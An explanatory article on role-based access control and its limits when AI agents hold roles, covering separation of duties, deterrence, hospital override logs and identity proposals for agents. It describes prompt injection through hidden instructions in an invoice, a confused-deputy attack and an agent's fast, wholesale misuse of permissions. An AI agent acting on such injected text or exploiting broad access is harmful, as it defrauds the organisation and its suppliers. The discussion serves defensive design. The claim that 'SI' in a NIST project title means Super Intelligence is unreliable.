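# Role-based access control for automated agents: accountability, deterrence and the limits of machine-checkable policy

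## How role-based access control works and whom it was built for

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way to decide who may do what in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as pharmacist or accounts clerk, and people who hold the job get those permissions. Two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a formal description of the method in 1992, and it has since become routine. US hospitals commonly use it to protect patient records, and the payment card industry's security standard requires firms to grant access by job function.

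The people who built RBAC had employees in mind. Organizations now hand parts of those employees' jobs to agents, meaning software, usually driven by a language model, that receives a goal and chooses its own steps and tool calls. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the access rules written for people, RBAC in particular, a "natural starting point" for agents. They doubt that RBAC is enough by itself and would add limits on accumulated risk. Their paper is the AI company Perplexity's response to a NIST request for information, and Perplexity runs agents of its own. RBAC developed under assumptions about its users that nobody wrote into its formulas, including that they act in good faith and fear consequences. The formulas are short, and this section presents them first.

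### Requests and the guard

In access control, the *principal* is whatever the system treats as the source of a request, whether a person, a program, a machine or an agent. The *object* is what the request concerns, such as a file or a supplier's record. The *operation* is the action requested on the object, such as reading, changing or paying it. A *permission* is the right to perform one operation on one object, for example "release" on "payment".

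In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson describes a guard, a piece of code between principals and objects that checks each request against a set of rules and either passes it on or blocks it. The sample rules in *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) include one that permits Jones to pay invoice 432 from account Q34 and another that permits "Process 1274", a running program, to rewind a tape drive. The general theory of access control therefore never required a principal to be human, and that restriction came in with RBAC.

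Three mechanisms make the guard useful, and Lampson calls them the gold standard because all three names begin with Au:

- *Authentication* establishes who made the request. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) put it as the question "Who said this?"
- *Authorization* settles whether that principal may perform that operation on that object.
- *Audit* keeps a record of the guard's decisions, so that somebody can work out later what happened and why.

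Authentication and authorization fail in different ways, though people often confuse them. If a thief logs in with a clerk's stolen password, authentication has failed, but authorization still works as designed because the guard gives the thief exactly the rights assigned to the clerk. If the clerk logs in as herself and finds that she can pay herself, the fault is in the authorization rules.

### Why roles

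In 1983 the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers recognized two ways of setting access rules. Under discretionary control, users who control an object decide who else may use it. Under mandatory control, the system compares secrecy labels on information with the clearances of the people asking for it.

In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that discretionary control was a poor main defence for companies and civilian agencies, and that mandatory control met a military need most of them did not have. A company owns its supplier file, so a clerk should not give others access to it. In their medical example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that authority to a nurse. Ferraiolo and Kuhn cared more about integrity, or "who can perform what acts on what information," than about who can read what, which is the military's main concern.

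They gave three rules:

1. A subject (their word for whoever is acting) can execute a transaction only if the subject has an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the subject has authorization to take on.
3. The transaction must be one that the active role has authorization to execute.

A transaction here is a procedure bound to the data it accesses. A bank teller who posts deposits and a supervisor who posts corrections may need the same read and write access to the same files, so file permissions alone cannot distinguish their jobs. Permissions for transactions can, because they also specify which program each person may run.

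The "only if" in the first rule carries over to the third, so holding the right role is necessary for access but does not guarantee it. An administrator can add further restrictions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn mention a trainee who holds the Supervisor role but can use only part of it.

Roles appealed to administrators because they saved work. For example, if ten clerks each need the same twelve permissions, granting them person by person takes 120 entries. Using a role takes 22, twelve for its permissions and ten for its members. When a clerk leaves, the administrator deletes one entry instead of finding and deleting twelve.

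### The formal core, in an accounts-payable office

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, turned the idea into a family of models that others could build on. The base model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, is a list of pairs recording which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, is a list of pairs recording which permissions belong to which roles.

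Role-based access control assigns users to roles and permissions to roles, and both assignments are many-to-many. A user can hold several roles, a role can have several holders, and the same permission can belong to more than one role.

Take an invented company with a small accounts-payable office, the department that pays suppliers. It has three employees, three roles and five permissions.

| Role | Permissions in the role | Holders |
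|---|---|---|
| Register supplier | create supplier record; change supplier's bank details | Ruth |
| Match invoice | read purchase order; mark invoice as matched | Ruth, Imran |
| Release payment | release payment | Imran, Marta |

"Matching" means checking that an invoice agrees with something the company ordered. The right-hand column is UA, which has five pairs, beginning with (Ruth, Register supplier). The middle column is PA, which also has five pairs.

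A session is one stretch of work by one user, roughly a login. Each session s belongs to a single user, user(s), for as long as it lasts. During it the user switches on some of her roles, and the model calls this set roles(s). She can switch on only roles that she holds:

roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

The permissions available in the session are all those attached to any role she has switched on:

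permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

In an example of a request that succeeds, Ruth logs in on Monday and activates the Match invoice role. An invoice for $8,400 (illustrative) from a paper merchant matches the purchase order, so she asks the system to mark it as matched. The guard confirms that the session belongs to Ruth, that Match invoice is active in it, and that the role contains the permission "mark invoice as matched". It then allows the request and records it in the audit log.

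Ruth then asks to release the payment. The guard refuses because no role active in her session contains that permission. She tries to activate Release payment, and the guard refuses again because the pair (Ruth, Release payment) is not in UA. The log now holds three entries for her.

Ruth left her other role, Register supplier, switched off while she was matching, so she could not change anyone's bank details by mistake. Sandhu and colleagues designed sessions partly to support least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. In the base model, though, the user alone chooses which roles to activate, so if Ruth were careless she could switch on all her roles in the morning and leave them on all day.

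The base model also does not control the sequence of actions. Nothing in UA or PA requires Ruth to match an invoice before Imran pays it. Sandhu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a purchase requisition must pass through several steps before it becomes a purchase order, and they place control of such sequences outside the scope of RBAC. The payment program or a further control on top of RBAC has to enforce the sequence.

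### Role hierarchies

Offices have ranks and overlapping roles, which a role hierarchy represents as a partial order on R, written r₁ ≥ r₂ when r₁ is senior to r₂. The senior role inherits every permission of the junior one, and anyone who holds the senior role also counts as a user of the junior one. The order is partial because some pairs of roles, such as Register supplier and Release payment, are different jobs with no ranking between them.

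If the company creates a role called Matching supervisor and places it above Match invoice, its holder can match invoices without a separate grant. Inheritance applies along the whole chain, so a role above Matching supervisor would also include the matching permissions. This means administrators have fewer grants to enter, but it also makes it easier to give somebody more access than anyone intended, which matters for the constraints below.

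### Static and dynamic separation of duties

Anyone who could do all three jobs in the office could register a fake supplier with her own bank account, match a fake invoice and pay herself. Separation of duties, an old accounting remedy, bars any single principal from carrying out all the steps of a sensitive transaction, so that fraud takes at least two people. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) merged the earlier work into one model and formally defined two versions of separation of duties. The American National Standards Institute adopted a version of that model in 2004.

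*Static separation of duties* limits which roles a user may hold. A constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a whole number of at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from rs. Formally, for every subset t of rs with at least n roles in it:

⋂ assigned_users(r) over all r in t = ∅

Pick any n roles from the set, write out who holds each one, and no name may appear on every list.

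The company adopts the constraint ({Register supplier, Release payment}, 2). Ruth registers suppliers, so if an administrator later tries to give her Release payment because Marta is on holiday, the system rejects the assignment before any payment is attempted. A larger n gives a looser rule. With all three roles in the set and n = 3, a user could hold any two but not all three. The standard's example is a firm that lets nobody hold three of its four purchasing roles.

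Role hierarchies complicate this. Suppose the company creates a Head of payables role senior to both Register supplier and Release payment. Its holder would inherit both roles without being assigned either, and the fraud would be possible again. Ferraiolo and colleagues prevent this by counting inherited roles as well as assigned ones, so nobody could be Head of payables under this constraint. Five years earlier, Sandhu and colleagues had left the matter open because they thought an organization may sometimes accept a senior role that breaks the rule.

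*Dynamic separation of duties* applies the same kind of limit within one session. A user may hold the conflicting roles but may not have n or more of them active together. For every session s and every constraint (rs, n):

| rs ∩ roles(s) | < n

A small office needs this flexibility because people cover for each other. Imran holds both Match invoice and Release payment. The company sets the dynamic constraint ({Match invoice, Release payment}, 2), so he cannot switch on Release payment while Match invoice is on.

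But this limit doesn't stop Imran from both matching an invoice and paying it. He can match the invoice at ten o'clock, then at five past drop Match invoice, activate Release payment and pay it, complying with the 2001 definition at every step. He might not even need to switch roles. The formula tests each session separately, so he could keep one role active in each of two browser windows, although the prose accompanying the definition applies the limit "within or across a user's sessions".

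In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn had used the same term for a stricter rule. A person could both initiate and authorize payments, but could never authorize a payment they had initiated. Applied to matching and paying, that rule stops Imran at five past ten. It takes more work to enforce, because checking roles is no longer enough and the system must also record who did what to each payment.

The per-session rule makes more sense in the 2001 paper's example. A cashier who wants to act as cashier supervisor must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the cash drawer and so finish that piece of work. When Imran switches roles, he doesn't have to finish work on an invoice first. A firm considering a product advertised as having "dynamic separation of duties" would do well to find out which version it provides.

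### What the models mean by "user"

None of these formulas depends on what the members of U are, so an administrator could include machines. Only the accompanying text restricts what U can contain.

Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that "a user in this model is a human being." They added that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots, immobile computers, or even networks of computers", but limited it to human beings for simplicity. The 2001 proposal has nearly the same passage, which defines a user as "a human being", notes that the concept could include machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", and limits it to a person "for simplicity reasons". Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 rules apply to "subjects" and have no such limit, although the role-holders in their examples are people such as doctors, tellers and pharmacists.

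The founders of the field foresaw that something other than a person might hold a role, but they set that case aside, which was fair at the time. Their examples were robots and immobile computers, which suggests that they had in mind equipment with a fixed identity rather than a program that reads the office mail and decides what to do about it.

The simplification matters, however. Sandhu and colleagues warn that constraints on user assignment work only if the organization is disciplined in giving out user identifiers: "There must be a one-to-one correspondence between user identifiers and human beings." If Ruth has two logins, one can hold Register supplier and the other Release payment without violating the static constraint. Human resources departments can count people, but it is much less clear how to count agents when a company can start twenty copies of one in a morning, and the formal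 model has no rule for doing so.

NIST returned to the subject in February 2026 with a draft concept paper by four of its staff, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, where most people write AI). It describes the appeal of agents to firms as decision-making at scale "with limited human supervision".

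### Scripts, workloads and agents

Non-human principals were doing office work long before language models, and they vary. For example, the company could automate the matching half of Ruth's job in three quite different ways.

A company could write a *fixed script* and run it under a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Every night the script compares new invoices with purchase orders and marks those that match to the cent, following steps a developer chose. Li and colleagues describe such traditional automation as narrow, predictable and explicitly specified. An administrator can work out which permissions the script needs by reading its code. Its typical weakness is authentication, since anyone who copies the service account's password can pose as the script.

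It could run the same program as a *workload with an attested identity*. A workload is a running copy of a program. The platform it runs on verifies which code is running and where, then issues the workload a short-lived cryptographic credential certifying both, so there is no long-lived password to steal. This answers "Who said this?" much better, but it does not change what the program will do once the guard lets it in.

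The company could instead give the work to an *agent*, with an instruction such as "clear this week's invoices". Li and colleagues describe how such systems build their own workflows as they run, choosing tools and chaining actions based on the results of earlier steps. When an invoice does not match, the agent might search the mailbox for a revised quote, write to the supplier, or conclude that the supplier's record is out of date and look for a way to correct it. The agent can also carry an attested identity, so the company will know exactly which agent took these actions.

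The agent is the hard case because nobody can list its steps in advance. An administrator therefore has to grant permissions broad enough for whatever steps it may take, and the text of an invoice can change those steps. The guard can still confirm that each request falls within the Match invoice role, but the role's breadth was safe for Ruth partly because of facts about her that UA and PA don't record.

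## What the classic models leave to accountability, deterrence and judgement

Ruth's Register supplier role lets her change any supplier's bank details at any hour and for any reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 600 suppliers. Her job requires perhaps two changes a week, each made after a supplier has written to request it and she has checked the request by phoning a number she already had. The guard would also let her change the details of all 600 suppliers by the end of the month, or replace the paper merchant's bank details with her cousin's.

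Let M be the set of actions Ruth's role permits and D the set her job requires. RBAC keeps her inside M but not inside D, which is far smaller. An administrator can shrink M, for example by giving each clerk half the suppliers, but each cut makes it more likely that M will exclude something in D. A supplier then goes unpaid because the right clerk is on holiday. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the same problem: too little access works like a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, and too much invites breaches. Desktop systems usually grant too much. Li and colleagues observe that people typically get access broad enough, in principle, "to cause significant mischief". The access rules are only part of the reason they mostly don't.

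### Six assumptions about the person in the role

Li and colleagues name three assumptions behind this generosity: most users act in good faith, audit and real-world consequences deter many of the malicious ones, and people act slowly, whether they are doing right or wrong. Security designers have generally tolerated the risk that remains when these assumptions fail.

They wrote this about desktop systems and did not apply it to RBAC in particular. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list for access control in general. The two papers share several authors, so the second restates the view and adds no independent support. Still, the list fits Ruth's office well.

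Roles in RBAC are safe only if three more things are true. Someone has to face the consequences of an action, so the name in the log must lead to a person who will still be there next month. The role holder has to judge what a permission is for, since the role doesn't record that. And separation of duties needs two people who check independently. If Marta releases whatever Ruth has matched without looking at it, only Ruth has checked it, even though the company has two logins.

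| Assumption | What the role leaves to it | In the accounts-payable office |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Most holders do not look for ways to abuse the role | Ruth could redirect a payment but has no wish to |
| Deterrence | Holders who feel tempted expect detection and punishment | Ruth knows that Marta reads the log of bank changes and that fraud would cost her the job |
| Human pace | Nobody can do much damage before somebody notices | A change of bank details, with the phone call, takes Ruth ten minutes (illustrative) |
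| Lasting identity | Each action leads back to one person who can answer for it later | The "Ruth" in March's log is the Ruth at the desk in June |
| Judgement about purpose | The holder can tell a proper use from one that is merely allowed | An email asks for new bank details in oddly bad English, so Ruth rings the supplier |
| Independence | People who check each other do not share the same interests, errors or instructions | Marta looks at the invoice herself before she pays it |

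The six overlap a little. Deterrence depends on lasting identity, because a punishment deters only those who expect to bear it. Good faith and judgement are easier to confuse, but a clerk can be loyal and still lack the judgement to spot a forged email.

### Where the assumptions appear in the older papers

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". It defines a user as the individual who is accountable for an identifiable set of activities, and a *protection group* as a principal that several individuals may use. The guard treats both kinds alike, but if three clerks share a login, the company can no longer tell from the log which of them changed the bank details.

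Saltzer and Schroeder also expected some protection to come from outside the computer. They wrote that contracts, ignorance and barbed wire fences could supply some of it, and that in some applications a code of ethics might be enough without any help from the machine. In one of their examples, a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but should not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems of the day could enforce such a limit on information after its release. The military handled the same problem on paper with a "Top Secret" label, which works because passing the document on carries severe penalties, even though the label doesn't physically prevent it.

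They also had a word for the judgement assumption. A *prescript* is a rule that the user must follow before getting access, meant to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". If the company makes Ruth type a reason before she changes a supplier's bank details, that is a prescript. A program can check that the box isn't empty, but Ruth has to decide whether the reason is good, and she may realize as she types it that it isn't.

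In another of their examples, an airline stops its reservation agents from printing passenger lists so that when a law enforcement agency asks for one, the request goes to the right level of management. The access rule determines who handles the request but leaves the judgement to that manager.

Human pace comes under "work factor", which compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone who types one every ten seconds (an illustrative rate) needs about 53 days to try them all. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a large computer might try a million a second. At that rate, trying them all takes less than half a second.

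The idea of independence comes from bookkeeping. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about leaked secrets. They described two commercial defences. The first is the *well-formed transaction*, which lets users change data only through procedures that keep the books consistent and leave a record, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The second is separation of duty. In a purchase, different people should authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so that a false entry by one of them will not match the others' entries.

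Separation of duty works as long as the people involved don't collude. Clark and Wilson sensibly suggested assigning people to steps at random, so that would-be conspirators could not count on being assigned together. The computer can check that two names differ, but it cannot detect whether the two people have agreed to collude.

Two checks can also fail together without collusion. Saltzer and Schroeder say that a lock with two keys in different hands is safe against any "single accident, deception, or breach of trust", a principle they call *separation of privilege*. But the lock is safe against a deception only if it fools no more than one of the key holders. If Ruth and Marta both believe the same forged email, that single deception is enough to open the lock, and two copies of one agent might well both accept the email.

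Lampson gave punishment the most weight. *Computer Security in the Real World* compares computers to houses. Locks usually discourage casual break-ins, though few front doors would stop a determined burglar, and the police make burglary a poor way to earn money. He concluded that detecting attacks and punishing attackers deserve a large share of the effort that designers usually spend on prevention.

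In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying too heavily on detection. They considered reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them, and gave the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily but has to wreck the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will see the damage. On a computer, however, a clever attacker can undo the changes and alter the records of them, so designers at the time seldom relied on this approach. Logs have since become harder to tamper with, but somebody still has to read them.

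### Optimistic security and breaking the glass

If access control already depends so heavily on good faith and audit, a designer could rely on them openly. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely consider the risks of *not* granting access. He described an "optimistic" access control system, which assumes that accesses are legitimate and provides for audit and recovery when they are not. Unlike with an ordinary guard, the main decision comes after the action, when someone reviews the record and reverses whatever was improper.

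An optimistic rule can work only where wrong actions can be undone. If Ruth wrongly changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and the next payment run is on Thursday, Marta has three days to restore the old ones before any harm is done. Once the payment has gone out and someone has emptied the receiving account, there may be nothing to recover. The rule therefore suits the Register supplier role better than the Release payment role.

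Hospitals have long used a version of this idea, usually called "break-the-glass" access after the cover on a fire alarm, and they have the best evidence on how it works. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the standard arrangement, in which a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a justification. The system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

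Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department. The system has no record of a treatment relationship between him and the doctor on duty, so it refuses to open his record but offers her an override. She types "unconscious, need medication history", the record opens, and the log marks the entry as an exception. The restriction no longer limits her, and the patient is now protected because the log names her and she expects somebody to ask about the entry.

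The case for letting clinicians override access restrictions is strong. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules, and that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. Health services differ in how much they restrict access beforehand. According to *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, all the UK's shared record systems had a break-the-glass mechanism for patients who were too ill or otherwise unable to consent. In Wales, clinicians had unrestricted access to the records, but all use was subject to audit. Norway's *Fact sheet 14 Access control* sets stricter written rules. Staff who grant themselves access must document why, and the organization must follow up "each separate incident" as a nonconformity,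 meaning a departure from the rules that needs an explanation.

The Norwegian rule makes sense if overrides are rare, but field evidence suggests that they can be common. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient record system, which made extensive use of exceptions. It reported that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptional. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were stock phrases or uninformative.

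*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, reports that in a Norwegian study of access control, 12,298 staff, about 45% of all users, authorized themselves to open approximately 50% of 100,000 patient records. These figures are rounded and second-hand, so they deserve some caution, but even if they are off by a factor of two, a large part of the staff was getting into records through a procedure meant for emergencies.

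Half of 100,000 records means at least 50,000 overrides to review. If each review takes five minutes (an illustrative figure), the job takes about 4,170 hours, more than two years of full-time work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* reached a similar result with a simulation of a fictional role-based system. It found that a complete audit of the override log was unfeasible at a large hospital, and that even a few percent of the entries made "a very large job".

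The roles were probably too narrow for the work, so a good part of D lay outside M and staff used the override to do their jobs, not to snoop. This still weakens security, because a nurse who looks up her neighbour leaves the same kind of entry as thousands of colleagues who were treating patients.

One remedy is to fix the roles so that overrides become rare again. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes an attempt at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, which based its access rules on a qualitative study and asked only users who fell outside them for a justification. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, welcomes secrecy undertakings, staff instructions and log checks, but holds that a care provider must still do similar groundwork by analysing needs and risks before it grants access.

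### The arithmetic of deterrence

An unread log can still deter people if they believe that someone might read it. How much it deters is a question that economists have a simple tool for. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, published in 1968, Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters someone when

g < p · s

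where g is the gain from the misuse, p is the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and s is the cost of the sanction to the offender. All three have to be in the same units, so s puts a money value on things like a lost job, legal penalties and a reputation.

Take two frauds that are open to Ruth, each worth $8,400, with a sanction worth $120,000 to her (all figures illustrative).

In the first, she replaces the paper merchant's bank details with her cousin's and waits for the next payment. The merchant will call when the money doesn't arrive, so p is high, say 0.8. Then p · s = $96,000, which is more than eleven times the gain, so an honest assessment of her prospects should stop her.

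In the second, she registers a cleaning company that doesn't exist, invents an invoice for $8,400 and marks it as matched. Marta sees a matched invoice and pays it. No real supplier is missing any money, so nobody calls to complain, and the fraud is detected only if Marta or an auditor decides to look into it. If p is 0.05, p · s = $6,000, which is less than the $8,400 gain. The threat of punishment therefore fails to deter her, even though the clerk, the sum and the punishment are the same as before.

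The break-even point is p = g/s, or 7% here. If Marta starts ringing a few new suppliers each month and this raises p to 0.10, p · s rises to $12,000 and the threat deters Ruth again. Doubling the sanction would have the same effect in the formula, but an employer has little room to do that, because it can dismiss her only once.

The same calculation explains why hospital overrides don't lead to widespread misuse. Suppose reviewers look at 2% of the log and recognize half of the misuse they see, so p is 0.01. If the sanction would cost a nurse $60,000, p · s is $600 (again illustrative). That is enough to deter her from looking up a neighbour out of idle curiosity, which might be worth $50 to her, but not from selling a celebrity's file to a newspaper that offers $5,000.

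The p in the formula is the employee's own estimate of the probability, which may be quite different from the true one. One well-publicized dismissal can raise it for a whole department without any extra auditing. The penalty, s, must also be one that the employer can actually impose. A Saudi official interviewed for *An examination of large-scale electronic health records implementation in Primary Healthcare Centers* described a policy of audits with a penalty "in the case of proven misuse". A log that shows an odd access but not the reason for it may not prove misuse, and so may not support a penalty.

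The formula also doesn't cover a large class of harm. If Ruth types a wrong digit in an account number, she gains nothing and isn't weighing up a choice, so g has no meaning. The prospect of blame might make her more careful in general, but the main protections against honest mistakes are her pace, her judgement and a colleague who checks. These protections matter even more for software that has no fears of its own. Du and colleagues assert that agents "are not themselves deterred by real-world consequences". If so, the s that matters would have to be someone else's.

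### Whether sanctions deter employees in practice

Becker's condition assumes a clerk who weighs the expected gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty. Research on employees suggests that the threat of sanctions has a modest and inconsistent effect on them.

In *A Review and Analysis of Deterrence Theory in the IS Security Literature* (2011), John D'Arcy and Tejaswini Herath found that some studies linked certain or severe punishment to less computer misuse, while others found no such link. Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel pooled the results in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (2019). They found that sanctions had an overall effect on rule-breaking, but that the effect depended on context and deterrence theory predicted behaviour better where the misuse was malicious. That fits the formula fairly well, since a clerk planning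 a theft has a g to weigh against the risk, while a clerk who shares a password to save a colleague five minutes probably doesn't think of herself as offending.

In the same year, Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot published *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, a wider meta-analysis of 95 empirical papers on why employees follow security policies. Employees' attitudes and personal ethics predicted compliance better than the punishment they expected.

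Much of this research relies on employees' reports of their own behaviour, or of what they would do in an imagined case. People who steal from their employers have good reasons not to say so on a questionnaire, so the findings are better evidence about everyday carelessness than about fraud.

Even so, they change how much weight to give the assumptions in the table. If ethics and attitudes matter more than expected punishment, then good faith protects an ordinary office more than deterrence does. The company is safe from Ruth mainly because she is honest, and only secondly because Marta reads the log. An employer that replaces Ruth with an agent had no reliable system of deterrence to give up.

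### Exposure before detection

Human pace is the easiest of the six assumptions to put a number on. If somebody in a role starts doing the wrong thing, whether from malice or by mistake, the damage continues until someone notices. The number of actions they get through in that time is

exposure = r × d

where r is the rate of action and d is the delay before detection. It can't exceed the number of things there are to act on, which for changes of bank details is the company's 600 suppliers.

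Suppose that Marta reviews the log of bank changes every morning, and that just after her review on Tuesday, the person or program in the Register supplier role begins entering wrong account numbers. Ruth takes ten minutes to enter each change, while an agent takes two seconds and can continue overnight. These figures are illustrative.

| | Ruth | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour (r) | 6 | 1,800 |
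| Working hours before the next review (d) | 8 | 24 |
| r × d | 48 | 43,200 |
| Suppliers with wrong details by then | 48 | 600 (all of them) |

The agent finishes the whole list in twenty minutes. Marta would have to notice within 96 seconds to limit it to the 48 suppliers Ruth could have reached. The role, permissions and review schedule are the same in both columns.

The comparison is a worst case for both, since neither is likely to spend a whole day doing only this. It also ignores that the company can reduce r directly. Li and colleagues list rate limits on sensitive operations among the controls that ordinary code can enforce whatever the model decides, and a limit of two changes an hour would bring the agent back to 48 a day. Ruth already had a natural limit, so nobody had to think of setting one for her.

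Ruth's slowness also helps in a way the formula leaves out. Suppose a bank sends round a notice about new account formats, and Ruth misreads it and starts "correcting" supplier records that were fine. When she phones the first supplier to confirm, the supplier is baffled, and by the second or third call she realises her mistake. An agent that skips the call because its permissions don't require one gets no such hint. Du and colleagues warn that agents may take actions that the rules technically permit but that a typical human user would rarely take. Rewriting every bank account in the supplier file in one morning would be an example.

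Faster alarms would help, and a program could easily flag a burst of changes within 96 seconds. Working out which changes are wrong takes longer. If Marta has to ring all 600 suppliers at five minutes a call, the calls will take 50 hours.

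## The case for giving each agent its own identity and role

The agent in that comparison held Ruth's role, and a company in a hurry would probably give it her password too. The agent could then start work within hours, because it would have all of Ruth's access and no administrator would have to set anything up. Many security specialists think such shortcuts cause much of the trouble with agents. They see an agent as a new kind of principal that poses a familiar problem, and they think the company should register it, give it its own credentials and role, and revoke them when the job ends.

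NIST is the most prominent supporter of this view. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on public comments on the February concept paper and describe many of the problems with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades".

People share passwords with agents, although security staff have long told them not to share passwords with anyone. Developers give agents API keys, long strings that a program presents to use an online service. A key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who copies it can use it, and developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. Administrators grant broad roles and never narrow them. Some employees run an agent on their own machine under their own account, so the log records the agent's actions as the employee's.

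All of this went wrong before language models existed, and NIST expects the speed and unpredictability of agents to make it worse.

Other supporters of this view differ over how much has to change. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues that security for agents doesn't need to start from scratch, and it advises builders to separate agents' permissions from people's. Microsoft keeps RBAC at the centre and wants narrower roles. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), with contributors from Google, IBM, Amazon and other firms, goes further, arguing that classic identity systems assume long-lived principals, coarse roles and one check at login, and that capable agents break all three assumptions. The Coalition would still build on existing systems, but add rules based on the agent's current task, software version and recent behaviour. 1Password, which sells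 a password manager, also wants authorization that adapts in real time.

Several of these firms sell identity products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. NIST has nothing to sell, but its project aimed from the start to apply existing standards, and not all of its commenters agreed with that approach. Galluzzo told a conference that the centre had received around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More commenters wanted standards to evolve than wanted a revolution.

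### From registration to retirement

The proposal follows an agent through seven steps, much as a personnel department follows an employee:

1. *Registration.* The company enters the agent in a registry with an identifier, a version, a purpose and the name of a person who answers for it.
2. *Credential.* The platform issues a credential that no person or other agent holds, for example a cryptographic key that never leaves secure hardware. For high-stakes agents, the Coalition would also tie the credential to a signed record of the code and model, so that nobody can swap the model and keep the identity.
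3. *Role assignment.* An administrator adds a pair to UA that links the agent to a role.
4. *Short-lived tokens.* The agent uses its credential to obtain a token, a signed pass that specifies a service and some actions and expires within minutes. When it expires, the agent asks for another.
5. *Review.* The owner regularly removes permissions that the agent no longer needs. Microsoft wants a fresh approval whenever the agent's work changes materially.
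6. *Revocation.* If something goes wrong, an administrator disables the identity and the agent gets no more tokens.
7. *Retirement.* When the job ends, the company erases the keys and cancels any rights the agent passed on to others, but keeps the logs.

Short token lifetimes mainly limit the damage from theft. If a token lasts 15 minutes (an illustrative figure), a thief who copies it from a log file can take at most 450 actions with it, at the earlier rate of 1,800 an hour. If he copied an API key that nobody changes for a year, he could use it for up to a year.

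Short-lived tokens do much less to stop an agent that has started doing the wrong thing, since it can request another when the old one expires. The company then needs to revoke the agent's access, which can take time to work. If a payment service checks only a token's expiry time, an agent could still complete up to 450 actions after an administrator disables it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants services to subscribe to revocation notices and reject cancelled tokens immediately. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse disabling an agent, just as they test any other feature.

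Proposals also differ on what should receive the identity. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with time limits on what the agent may do. The Coalition recommends an identity for each running copy. If the company starts twenty copies of an agent in a morning under one identity, the log can't show which copy made a mistake. Separate identities make this possible, but they fill the registry with entries that are out of date by the afternoon.

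The Coalition advises eliminating shared accounts, but it also allows an exception that conflicts with this advice. In what it calls the "crew" pattern, collaborating agents share one service account. As with three clerks who share one login, the account doesn't identify which of them acted.

### NIST's ten tenets

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post with three co-authors, set out ten tenets for such systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them to the following:

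- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- The agent's actions go into a record that it cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

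The separation between permission and decision matters for an agent that reads the office mail. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. This is *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. The hidden instructions can change what the agent tries to do, but they should not affect the guard, which looks up the agent's permissions in tables that the agent can't edit.

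The tenets are meant to work together. NIST gives the example of a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority. Preventing this requires delegation (covered in the next section), least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

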